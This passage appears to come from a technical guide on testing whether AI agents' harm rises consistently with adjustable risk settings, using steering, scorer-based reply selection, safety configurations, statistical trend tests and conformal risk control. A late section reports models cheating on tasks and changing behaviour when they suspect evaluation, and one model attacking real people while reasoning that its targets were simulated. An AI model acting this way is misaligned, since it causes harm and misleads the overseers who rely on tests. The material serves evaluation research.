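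As the steering strength increased, the share of under-steered replies fell steadily and the share of over-steered replies rose steadily. The share of successful replies, which were all the rest, rose and then fell. Overall success was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and on how the engineers found the direction. Success was low partly because the useful range of strengths differed between concepts, so any one strength was too weak for some and too strong for others. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered with a small increase in strength.

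The strength α also has no common scale. In two of the models, a direction taken from a trained classifier needed values of α about 20 times larger than one taken from a difference of averages.

An engineer can search for a good steering strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues trained a predictor that uses the activations from the first few words of a reply to estimate whether steering will succeed. Trying up to 20 of its top-ranked strengths achieved about 98% of the success of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as much text. But because the strength varies by prompt, the owner no longer has a single setting to adjust.

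### Telling a reversal from noise

An incoherent reply counts as over-steered whether or not it contains the concept, so a fall in success doesn't show that the concept became weaker. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) measured the concept and coherence separately in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a Llama model towards six emotions at eight strengths, using 19 prompts. Each of 190 people read the replies to one prompt and rated every reply from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy it was to understand. The table gives average ratings of the target emotion, with standard deviations in brackets.

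| Strength | Anger | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 (1.82) | 2.57 (2.57) |
| 0.05 | 1.11 (2.03) | 3.46 (2.63) |
| 0.10 | 1.97 (2.45) | 3.57 (2.58) |
| 0.15 | 1.63 (2.26) | 3.81 (2.51) |
| 0.20 | 2.34 (2.58) | 4.11 (2.60) |
| 0.25 | 2.95 (2.69) | 4.28 (2.43) |
| 0.30 | 3.36 (2.83) | 4.63 (2.38) |
| 0.35 | 3.10 (2.76) | 3.83 (2.62) |

The average anger rating fell at two steps, from 1.97 to 1.63 and from 3.36 to 3.10. If the 190 ratings at each strength were independent, these falls would be about 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors, small enough to arise easily by chance. Even if anger truly rose by the same amount at every step, this much noise would produce at least one fall in about half of experiments. The overall rise from 0.91 to 3.10 is about nine standard errors, so the steering clearly worked.

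Joy's fall from 4.63 to 3.83 is about 3.1 standard errors, so it is much more likely to be a real reversal. It is still not certain, because the ratings aren't independent. Ten people rated each text, and there was only one text per prompt at each strength, so a few unusual texts among the 19 could have caused the fall.

Steering also had side effects. Steering towards anger raised the average disgust rating from 0.70 to 2.68, and steering towards disgust cut comprehensibility from 5.83 to 2.77. An owner who steers a model towards caution should therefore check what else changes.

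### Prompts that respond backwards

Even when each increase in steering strength makes a model more cautious on average, it can make the model less cautious on some prompts, which researchers call anti-steerable samples. Suppose steering raises the chance that a model refuses a dangerous request by 20 percentage points for four fifths of requests and lowers it by 10 points for the rest. The average chance of refusal rises by 14 points, even though refusal becomes less likely for one request in five.

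Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were better separated along the steering direction. Agreement matters because the steering vector is an average over the training examples. If three of four examples point one way and the fourth points the opposite way, the average points the same way as the three, so adding it pushes prompts like the fourth in the wrong direction.

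Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The wordings produced different directions but performed similarly, and they tended to do well or badly on the same sets among the 36, so better wording is unlikely to solve the problem. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. An engineer can at least measure how well the training examples agree before relying on a steering vector.

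### Choosing among replies under a limit

An owner can also leave the model alone and control which of its replies reach the user. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, developed a method that works even when the owner has no access to the model's internals. A program collects several candidate replies and adds a refusal as a fallback. A scorer, which can be the same model or a separate one, rates every reply for helpfulness and risk. If Mᵢ is how much more helpful reply i is than the refusal, and Δᵢ is how much riskier, the program chooses the probability πᵢ of sending each reply by solving

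$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i M_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\Delta_i\le T .$$

T is a risk budget. If no mixture of replies satisfies the limit, the user gets the refusal.

For each prompt, this is the same problem as the delivery robot's choice between speeds, so the proof about totals applies here too. With the same tie rule, neither scored helpfulness nor scored risk falls as T rises. The program can also solve the problem exactly, because there are only a few candidates. If actual harm falls as the budget rises, the cause is therefore probably the scorer or the unit of risk.

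Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested the method on 440 dangerous requests, each with 16 ready-made replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The scorer was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to detect unsafe text. They tried twelve budgets, eight of which appear here.

| Budget T | Expected share of unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9% |
| −5 | 1.1% |
| −2 | 15.5% |
| −1 | 27.2% |
| 0 | 39.7% |
| 1 | 50.3% |
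| 2 | 60.2% |
| 5 | 72.5% |

The share of unsafe replies rose with each increase across the twelve budgets, so higher budgets did allow more harm. But the budget's value is a misleading measure of the actual risk. A budget of 0 should mean no more risk than a refusal, yet nearly 40% of the selected replies were unsafe. Picking one of the 16 replies at random would have given only about 30%.

Part of the problem is the scorer, which agreed with the human labels 75% of the time but missed 42% of the unsafe replies. The program searches for helpful replies with low risk scores, so it tends to pick unsafe ones that the scorer missed.

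Averaging the logarithms of probabilities adds to the problem, because it can understate the chance of harm. Suppose a refusal has a 0.5% risk, one reply has a 50% risk and another has a 0.005% risk. The first reply is a hundred times riskier than the refusal and the second is a hundred times safer. Even with a perfect scorer, the method would count a fair coin toss between the two replies as no extra risk, although the actual chance of harm is about 25%.

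A simpler program discards every reply whose estimated risk is above a cutoff, then sends the most helpful one left. Its permissions are nested, so any reply allowed at one cutoff is also allowed at every higher one. In the same test, the share of unsafe replies rose with each step up through seven cutoffs, from 10.9% at 0.1 to 22.0% at 0.9. A cutoff is easier to understand than a budget, but even the strictest one tested let through about ten times as many unsafe replies as a budget of −5.

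### How accurate the scorer has to be

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than ε, an owner can keep the true value within T by setting the budget to T − 2ε. The margin is 2ε because the scores of the reply and the refusal may each be wrong by up to ε.

By the same reasoning, the looser of two budgets is guaranteed to bring more true risk if the program uses both fully and they differ by more than 2ε. The refusal is the same at both budgets, so its error cancels out. With a smaller difference, the looser budget can bring less true risk. For example, if ε is 0.5, cutting the budget from 2 to 1.5 could raise the true risk from 1.5 to 2. These values are on the method's logarithmic scale, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the probability of harm.

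A scorer that misses 42% of unsafe replies is unlikely to have a small ε. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also added random noise to the scores at a budget of −2. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 barely changed the share of unsafe replies, from 15.5% to 15.8%, but a standard deviation of 5 raised it to 23.3%. This is encouraging, but random errors partly cancel out over many replies, while the errors of a scorer that always overlooks one kind of harm do not.

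The scorer can matter more than the budget. When models rated the 16 replies themselves, the unsafe share was 5.1% with Llama-2-7B's scores and 41.5% with scores from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The 41.5% result was worse than those of all six simpler selection rules that Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tried with Llama-3.2-1B.

### Limiting the harm in every reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit that applies to each reply instead of to the average across replies. Their program tracks the remaining budget while the model writes. Harmful text uses up the budget, and nothing restores it. A reply that exhausts its budget receives such a bad score that an ideal program would never choose it if an alternative existed. They prove that, under this rule, an optimal policy with a finite score stays within the budget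 with probability 1.

In practice, the program extends several drafts a few words at a time and keeps the most promising. A small trained network can predict which drafts will finish within the budget. At a budget of 10, all replies from Beaver-7B, a model with safety training, stayed within the limit, as did 91% of replies from Alpaca-7B, which had none. The proof doesn't cover the other 9% because it assumes a perfect search, but the program can choose only among the drafts it samples. Harm was also scored by an automated cost model, and these results don't account for its mistakes.

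When the limit applies to every reply, the earlier proof shows that the worst reply's scored cost must rise with the budget, but the average can fall. Suppose the best policy at a budget of 5 always gives replies with a cost of 5, while the best policy at a budget of 10 gives a reply with a cost of 10 one time in ten and a cost of 0 otherwise. Raising the budget doubles the worst cost but cuts the average from 5 to 1. Ji and colleagues report results for only one budget, so their experiment doesn't show how their program responds to a change in budget.

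### Changing written safety rules

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, trained models to follow a safety configuration, a written description of what is and isn't allowed. A game company's configuration, for example, permits graphic fights with blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. The model's provider reviews each configuration before adding it to the instructions, and ordinary users can't change it.

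For training, Zhang and colleagues divided risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and wrote configurations that allowed different combinations of these categories. They paired each request with configurations that allowed all, some or none of the risks it involved. They penalized replies slightly for each allowed risk, more for not answering the request, and most for a forbidden risk. The small penalty for allowed risks works like the tie rule for budgets.

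The test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 3,200 requests. Three of the eight test configurations involved kinds of risk absent from training. In the table, "permitted" means a helpful reply that followed the configuration, and "forbidden" means one that broke it.

| Method | Permitted, familiar rules | Forbidden, familiar rules | Permitted, new rules | Forbidden, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
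| Configuration and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Training to follow configurations | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training roughly doubled the share of helpful, permitted replies but nearly tripled the share of forbidden ones. Human judges found a similar rate of forbidden replies, 8%, on 200 requests with five realistic configurations.

These results show how well the model followed each configuration, but not how its behavior changed between configurations. For example, allowing violence might also make a model more willing to write hate speech, which remains forbidden. An average over all configurations could easily hide this. *Palette* (2026) measures refusal rates separately in allowed and forbidden areas, which is more revealing because it shows whether refusals of hate speech fall when only violence becomes allowed.

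Configurations also can't all be ranked from strictest to loosest. One that allows violence and hate speech is looser than one that allows only violence, but one that allows only violence can't be ranked against one that allows only hate speech. Some simpler switches can't be fully ranked either. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes a model by Si and colleagues with constructive, unfiltered and refusing modes. The unfiltered mode is clearly the riskiest, but the other two differ mainly in how they avoid harm.

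If the owner combines configurations with a scorer, the scorer has to follow the new rules too. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a scorer that takes a written configuration and returns a verdict and a score from 0 to 1 meant to reflect how serious a violation is. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether scorers can apply single rules, rules that depend on one another, and unfamiliar sets of rules. It includes distractor rules that resemble the conversation but don't apply to it. A scorer that wrongly applies distractors may make different errors under different configurations, so the measured harm at two settings could be in the wrong order even if the scorer is accurate at one of them.

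### What a user can predict from one step

| Setting | What one step towards more risk should do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | shift the average behaviour, within a tested range | the size of the shift, individual prompts, side effects |
| Budget for choosing replies | keep scored risk level or raise it | actual harm and the size of any change |
| Written configuration | allow the content it names | whether the model obeys, and whether other behaviour changes |

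Equal steps had very unequal effects in the experiments. A step of 0.05 in steering strength changed the average anger rating by between −0.34 and +0.86. Raising the selection budget from −10 to −5 increased the share of unsafe replies by 0.2 percentage points, but raising it from −2 to −1 increased the share by almost 12 points. A user could predict the direction of the change more reliably with the selection budget, but would need measurements to predict its size with either method.

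Users can see most clearly what should change when the configuration is written, because they can read the new permission. The permission still has to be enforced, and a scorer can help. When Zhang and colleagues had their trained model check its own replies and replace any it judged unsafe with refusals, forbidden replies under familiar rules fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but helpful, permitted replies also fell, from 52.0% to 45.5%. A scorer that always agreed with the test's evaluator would have removed every forbidden reply and kept every permitted one, so the scorer's errors account for both the remaining 3.0% of forbidden replies and the loss of 6.5 percentage points in helpful ones.

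## Testing whether behaviour follows the setting

An owner can test how an agent responds to its risk setting by running the same scenarios at several levels and counting the harm at each. Chance alone can make a lower level show more harm than the next one up. Even an agent whose harm rises with the setting may be choosing inconsistently.

### Running the test

The owner should choose a measure of harm, such as accidents per delivery, before the first run. Anyone who chooses among several measures afterwards can usually find one that rises steadily with the setting.

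The test needs at least five levels, including some that the agent never trained on. A test with fewer levels can easily miss a reversal. The robot with the entropic risk measure took the parcel-losing route only when β was between −1.39 and −0.69, so a test at 0, −0.5 and −2 would have missed this.

Only the allowed risk level should change between runs. Each run starts in a fresh session, every level gets the same scenarios, and the owner alternates between levels so that a software update halfway through doesn't affect only some levels.

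Testing a language model requires further precautions because the model may react to details that shouldn't matter. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends describing the same choice in several ways and counting any resulting inconsistency against the model. The order of the options also matters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. Nine of the models put, on average, more than 95% of their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each real choice twice, with the labels swapped, and averaged out the bias.

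The owner should repeat runs, since many agents act partly at random, but adding new scenarios usually provides more information than repeating old ones. If 2,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 20 runs each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, they estimate the overall harm rate only as precisely as about 690 independent runs would. Comparisons between levels lose less precision, because every level is tested on the same scenarios.

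Finally, the owner should record total reward and total cost separately from single actions, such as which shortcuts the robot used. Even an ideal agent can start or stop taking a particular action as its allowed risk changes, so the owner can't tell whether anything is wrong from a record that mixes single actions with the totals.

### Five measures

Suppose the delivery robot makes 2,000 test runs at each of six limits on its accident rate.

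| Limit | Runs with an accident | Measured rate | Best rising fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1.0% | 18 | 0.9% | 0.85% |
| 1.5% | 16 | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| 2.0% | 30 | 1.5% | 1.45% |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.4% | 1.45% |
| 3.0% | 52 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The measured accident rate is below the stated limit every time, but that doesn't prove the true rate is. Eight accidents in 2,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.8%, so the robot may be exceeding its strictest limit.

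*The share of adjacent levels in the wrong order* is 40%, because two of the five steps go down. If the setting had no effect, about half would go down, so on this measure alone the robot's behaviour looks almost unrelated to its setting.

The *largest reversal* is the biggest fall in the rate between any stricter level and any looser one, here 0.1 percentage points. The owner should compare all pairs of levels, not just neighbouring ones, because small falls can add up. For example, rates of 1.5%, 1.4%, 1.3% and 1.2% fall by only 0.1 points at each step, but the largest reversal is 0.3 points.

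The accident rate jumps most when the limit is raised from 2.5% to 3%. It rises by 1.2 points, which nearly doubles it. The jump is in the right direction, but a user who expects equal steps to have similar effects would want to know about it.

Measuring *the share of actions that break nesting* requires a record of individual actions. The robot that chose among three shortcuts stopped taking a and b at some higher budget but kept taking c once it had started, so two of its three actions broke nesting. If an agent acts at random, the owner compares how often it takes each action in the same scenarios as the budget rises, and counts only drops too large to be chance.

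### Fitting a curve that never falls

The last column of the table comes from isotonic regression, which finds the never-falling sequence closest to the measured rates. If hᵢ is the measured rate at level i and nᵢ the number of runs, it chooses fitted rates mᵢ to solve

$$\min_{m_1\le m_2\le\dots\le m_6}\ \sum_i n_i\,(h_i-m_i)^2 .$$

To do this by hand, one goes from the strictest level to the loosest. Whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, one replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of runs. Here 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.85, and 1.5 and 1.4 become 1.45. If an average is lower than the rate before it, one includes that earlier level in the average too. Rates of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.5 first become 1.0, 0.85 and 0.85, and then all three become 0.9.

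The fit shows what the data would look like if the agent never responded in the wrong direction, and the measured rates are not surprisingly far from it. The dip from 0.9% to 0.8% is about a third of a standard error, and the dip from 1.5% to 1.4% is about a quarter. If the fitted rates were the true ones, about two thirds of repeated tests would contain at least one dip this large between neighbouring levels.

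An isotonic fit always removes reversals, real ones included, so the owner should publish the measured rates next to the fitted ones.

### Testing for a trend

A trend test asks whether harm tends to rise with the level at all. If each run either causes harm or doesn't, the Cochran–Armitage test is suitable. With xᵢ harmful runs out of n at level i, and an overall harm rate of p̄, it computes

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i (i-\bar\imath)\,x_i}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\;n\sum_i (i-\bar\imath)^2}} ,$$

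where ī is the average level, 3.5 for six levels. Accidents at loose levels push Z up and accidents at strict levels push it down, so Z would be near zero if the setting had no effect. The robot's Z is 132/20.9, or about 6.3 standard errors, so its accident rate does respond to the setting.

If harm comes in degrees, such as the cost of repairs, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test serves the same purpose. It takes every pair of runs from different levels and counts how often the run at the looser level caused more harm. It then compares this count with the count expected if the level made no difference.

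A significant trend doesn't rule out a reversal. Suppose the robot had 30 accidents at the 1.5% limit and only 4 at the 2% limit, with the other results unchanged. Its accident rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.2% between those limits. That drop is about 4.5 standard errors, much too large to be chance, but Z for the trend would still be 5.6.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found the same combination in language models. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements describing outcomes, from least to most desirable. Models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose a statement at least as often when it describes something better, so the curve of its choice rates across the seven versions should never fall. Averaged over 16 model configurations, the trend was significant in 77.2% of the curves, and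 a fitted curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation. But only 59.5% of the actual curves never fell.

Some of those falls may be noise, since one trial in 20 is enough to make a curve fail. Noise probably doesn't explain all of them, because the models mostly made the same choice nearly every time.

With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of curves that never fell (80.1%) but the lowest share with a significant trend (58.0%). A curve that never falls may simply be flat, which would mean the model isn't responding to the setting, so an owner should always report the trend alongside the reversals.

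A model's choices need to be tested directly, because it may rank level 4 as permitting more risk than level 3 without acting on the difference. Ajayi and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4 without reasoning. When it compared two versions of the same statement, it preferred the better one 99% of the time. But when it compared those versions with other statements, only 41.3% of its preference curves consistently rose or stayed level as the version improved.

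### How many runs a comparison needs

To tell harm rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each level needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 runs per level. With 2,000, the owner would miss the difference nearly half the time. Telling 0.8% from 0.9% takes about 132,000, so few owners will ever know whether a dip that small is real. It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a reversal would matter and plan the test to detect that.

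Matching the runs, so that both levels face the same scenarios, can greatly reduce the number needed. In the best case, a simulator replays exactly the same traffic at both levels, and every delivery that ends in an accident at the stricter level also does at the looser one. The levels then differ only in the 1% of deliveries that end in an accident at the looser level alone, and about 800 runs per level are enough. Matching is less effective for a language model that samples its words at random, because it can behave differently on two runs of the same scenario.

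An owner who tests each of the five steps separately at the 5% level has up to a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. The largest reversal is also likely to be an overestimate, because the owner picked it for its size. The owner can address both problems by running the two levels concerned again and calling the reversal confirmed only if it reappears in the new runs.

### Whether an allowed choice is still made

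Harm can rise with each increase in the limit even if the agent chooses inconsistently. In the table, the robot's accident rate at the 2.5% limit was 1.4%, which would also have been acceptable at the 1.5% limit. By property α, an ideal robot would have used the same policy at both limits, but this robot's rate at the 1.5% limit was 0.8%. The difference is 1.8 standard errors, and the true rate at the looser limit could easily be a little above 1.5%. The results therefore don't yet establish that the robot chose inconsistently, but they justify more runs at those two limits.

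For each pair of levels, the owner measures the risk of the policy the agent uses at the looser one. If this risk is clearly within the stricter limit, the agent should behave the same way at the stricter level, or at least earn the same reward at the same risk. The test applies to whole policies. For example, the robot with three shortcuts uses a and c at a budget of 4. At a budget of 3, it is right to use a and b, even though c alone would fit.

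This is a revealed-preference test, which checks someone's choices for consistency without requiring them to say what they want. Economists have two standard versions. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out choosing x when y is available and then choosing y when x is available. The generalised axiom (GARP) also rules out longer loops, such as x over y, y over z and z over x.

With a single risk budget, comparing the agent's choices at pairs of levels is enough to detect any inconsistency. In any loop of preferences, there must be a stricter level where the agent passed over the policy it chose at the loosest level in the loop. The policy it chose instead was also allowed at the loosest level, so the two choices contradict each other.

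When different harms have separate limits, an agent's choices can form a cycle that comparing them two at a time doesn't reveal. Suppose a robot has three plans, which risk injuring pedestrians, breaking parcels and damaging shop fronts respectively, and each of three settings forbids one of these harms. The robot risks pedestrians rather than parcels when shop-front damage is forbidden, parcels rather than shop fronts when pedestrian injury is forbidden, and shop fronts rather than pedestrians when parcel breakage is forbidden. Any two settings have only one plan in common, so no pair of choices violates WARP, but the three together violate GARP.

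### How consistently language models choose

GARP is useful for testing because of a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. As Andrews explains, a set of purchases at different prices and incomes satisfies GARP exactly when a single utility function could account for all of them. The tester can therefore check the choices without knowing which ones are right.

Few choosers satisfy GARP perfectly, so studies often report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). This measures how much one must shrink every budget, when working out what else the chooser could have afforded, to remove the contradictions. An index of 1 means no shrinking, and 0.95 means shrinking by 5%.

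*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 25 budgets in each of four areas: risky investments, payments at different times, sharing with others and food. According to Andrews, the average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets, so there were fewer chances for choices to contradict each other.

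*GARP-EFM* (2026) applied the exact test to an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 portfolio choices. Only 20 of the participants satisfied GARP, so human performance is a low standard for an agent, and an owner who requires a perfect score is asking for more than most participants achieved.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) used a design closer to a risk setting. Models answered the same moral survey repeatedly while the set of available answers changed, which tested whether they still chose an answer that remained available. According to Andrews, different models made different choices.

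Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and then choose again with a third portfolio added that was worse than both. The third portfolio should not affect how strongly a model prefers one of the original two, but it did for all twelve. On an index where 1 means no effect, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A model would score 0.92 if the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.12 if it changed them by a factor of about 15.

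The models' rankings were much steadier than the strength of their preferences. Eleven of the twelve models preferred a to c at least 95% of the time when they preferred a to b and b to c. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time. Adding a useless option is therefore likely to change which option a model chooses only when the model is nearly indifferent. That could still matter for a risk setting, because a looser level also adds options. A model might switch between two actions that both levels allow just because a third became available.

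These models had to answer with a single token and no reasoning, so they may have done worse than models that can reason first. In tests by Ajayi and colleagues, 58.6% of GPT-5.4's curves never fell when it used reasoning, compared with 41.3% when it didn't. A larger model was not reliably better, since the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3% with reasoning.

Results from one test may not carry over to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also cites a finding that expert personas, such as "economist", substantially reduce compliance with GARP, a condition for consistent choice. Owners often state a risk level through a persona, so they should run the test with that persona.

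These studies show that models can be inconsistent, but none of them varied a limit on risk, so they don't show how often a risk setting causes inconsistency. Passing a consistency test would not make an agent safe, because, as Andrews stresses, perfectly consistent choices can serve a terrible goal.

### What to check after a confirmed reversal

A confirmed fall in harm as the risk budget rises could have several causes. The easiest to check are those in which the agent is not at fault.

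| Question | Where to look | Likely cause if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did a single action disappear while total risk stayed level or rose? | total cost in the same runs | one action replaced another, as in an ideal agent |
| Did one kind of harm fall while another rose? | a separate count for each harm | the agent traded harms under a shared budget |
| Does the reversal vanish when the owner scores the runs with the agent's own cost formula? | recorded runs, with the agent's discounting and weights | the owner measured a different cost |
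| Is the order right at the levels used in training? | a list of those levels | the agent never learned this level |
| Did the agent's own risk estimate rise while harm fell? | logged estimates at both levels | the agent misjudged the risk |
| Did the agent's own risk estimate fall too? | logged estimates, then rewards at both levels | the agent failed to find its best policy |

The first three questions can be answered from the existing records alone. The fourth comes before the last two because an unfamiliar level can cause either of the faults those two are meant to detect, and the owner may be able to solve the problem by not offering that level.

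The last two faults need different repairs. If the agent's risk estimates rose while harm fell, it put its choices in the right order but needs better estimates. If the estimates also fell, it got the order wrong even by its own estimates, so better estimates alone would not help.

Language models usually keep no such estimates. The owner can instead write the measured risk of each option into the instructions at both levels and repeat the test. If the reversal disappears, the model had probably misjudged the risks. If it remains, the model had the risks in its instructions and still did not use them properly. The extra text may itself make the model more cautious, so the owner should check whether the same level still has the higher harm rate, rather than compare the rates themselves before and after the text was added.

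These checks assume the allowed risk is set as a budget. If it is set through a risk-aversion parameter instead, the owner should first check for reswitching by scoring both policies on the more cautious agent's measure.

### When the agent suspects a test

A test predicts behaviour in real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and many language models now suspect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make these systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

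A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped at least one choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

Two experiments measured the effect directly. In one, which was small and tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

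In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved its results in opposite directions. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

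If suspicion lowers harm by the same proportion at every level, the measured rates are wrong but the levels stay in the right order. But some levels may arouse more suspicion than others, since an instruction to take large risks may look like a test. Suppose an agent's true harm rates are 1% at one level and 3% at the next, and suspicion cuts harm by four fifths, about as much as the extra line did for Fable 5.2. If the agent suspects a test in 20% of runs at the stricter level and 95% at the looser one, the measured rates are 0.84% and 0.72%. The test then shows a reversal that doesn't exist in real use, and it could hide a real one in the same way.

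An owner can check whether an agent suspects a test by reading its reasoning, where available, and comparing how often it mentions a test at each level. A lack of mentions is weak evidence, since a model can suspect a test without writing so. A stronger check is to add a line about testing to half of the runs at every level. If the line changes the amount of harm much more at one level than at another, the ranking of the levels by harm in the test is poor evidence of their ranking in real use. Scenarios copied from real deliveries also give the agent less reason for suspicion than invented ones.

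*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to recreate a July 2026 AISI test in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

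## Calibrating the setting against measured harm

Suppose the delivery robot's software gives every planned delivery a danger score from 0 to 100. The robot makes the delivery itself if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise hands it to a human courier. The owner can raise or lower the threshold, but can't tell from a threshold of 40 how many accidents to expect. They would rather state a limit, such as "at most 2% of deliveries end in an accident", and derive the threshold from it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for doing this.

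### Choosing the threshold

1. The owner collects a calibration sample of n deliveries like those the robot will face, none of them used in training. The robot makes all of them, and the owner records each score and whether there was an accident.
2. The owner gives each delivery a loss between 0 and 1 at every threshold τ. Here the loss Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if delivery i ended in an accident and its score was at or below τ. Otherwise it is 0, because the robot either did no harm or would have handed the delivery over.
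3. The owner picks the loosest threshold that keeps an adjusted average loss within the limit b:

$$\frac{L_1(\tau)+\dots+L_n(\tau)+1}{n+1}\ \le\ b .$$

With 999 deliveries and a limit of 2%, the number of accidents plus one, divided by 1,000, may not exceed 0.02, so the rule allows at most 19 accidents. The owner lists the accidents from the lowest score to the highest and sets the threshold just below the twentieth score. If there were fewer than 20 accidents, the robot can make every delivery.

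The added 1 counts the next delivery as an accident because its outcome is still unknown. Because of it, small samples can't support strict limits. Even with no accidents, the owner needs 49 deliveries to promise a 2% limit and 999 to promise 0.1%.

The rule keeps average harm close to the limit when the sample is large. If scores vary continuously and the loosest threshold would break the limit, the average harm is at least b − 2/(n+1), or 1.8% in this example. The gap can be larger in small samples. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026), an image classifier with 50 calibration images and a limit of 15% had an average loss of 14.21%. The paper's refinement of the rule raised this to 14.95% and let the classifier give more specific answers.

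### Why the rule works

The proof compares the owner's threshold with one that the owner could set only by knowing the next delivery's outcome in advance.

1. Suppose the owner had the results of all 1,000 deliveries, including the next one, and chose the loosest threshold with at most 20 accidents.
2. If the next delivery is like the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The chance that it is one of the 20 accidents is at most 2%.
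3. The owner's real threshold is never looser than this one, because 19 accidents in 999 deliveries can become at most 20 in 1,000.
4. A stricter threshold never turns a safe delivery into an accident, so the real threshold also keeps the chance at or below 2%.

The last step requires the loss to be monotone in the threshold. This holds for the robot because a stricter threshold only makes it hand more deliveries to the courier, and the owner counts those as harmless.

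### What the promise covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 2% is an average over both new deliveries and possible calibration samples. An owner has only one sample, which may contain unusually few accidents. If the rule allows 19 accidents in 999 deliveries, the true accident rate will be above 2% for nearly half of all samples and above 2.6% for about one in ten. An owner who wants to be 90% sure of staying within 2% should allow only 13 accidents.

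*CASEL* (2026) gives this stronger kind of guarantee for agents that use software tools. For a single fixed threshold, it adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the harm rate measured over n cases, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 999 cases and δ at 10%, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so an owner could not guarantee a harm rate of 2% or less even if none of the cases caused harm. The margin is this large because the formula doesn't account for the low variance of rare events.

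The owner also has to say what the 2% is a percentage of. The rule limits accidents as a share of all deliveries, including those the courier makes. If the robot makes only one delivery in ten, up to 20% of its own deliveries could end in accidents. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents that operate phone apps. It describes a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones.

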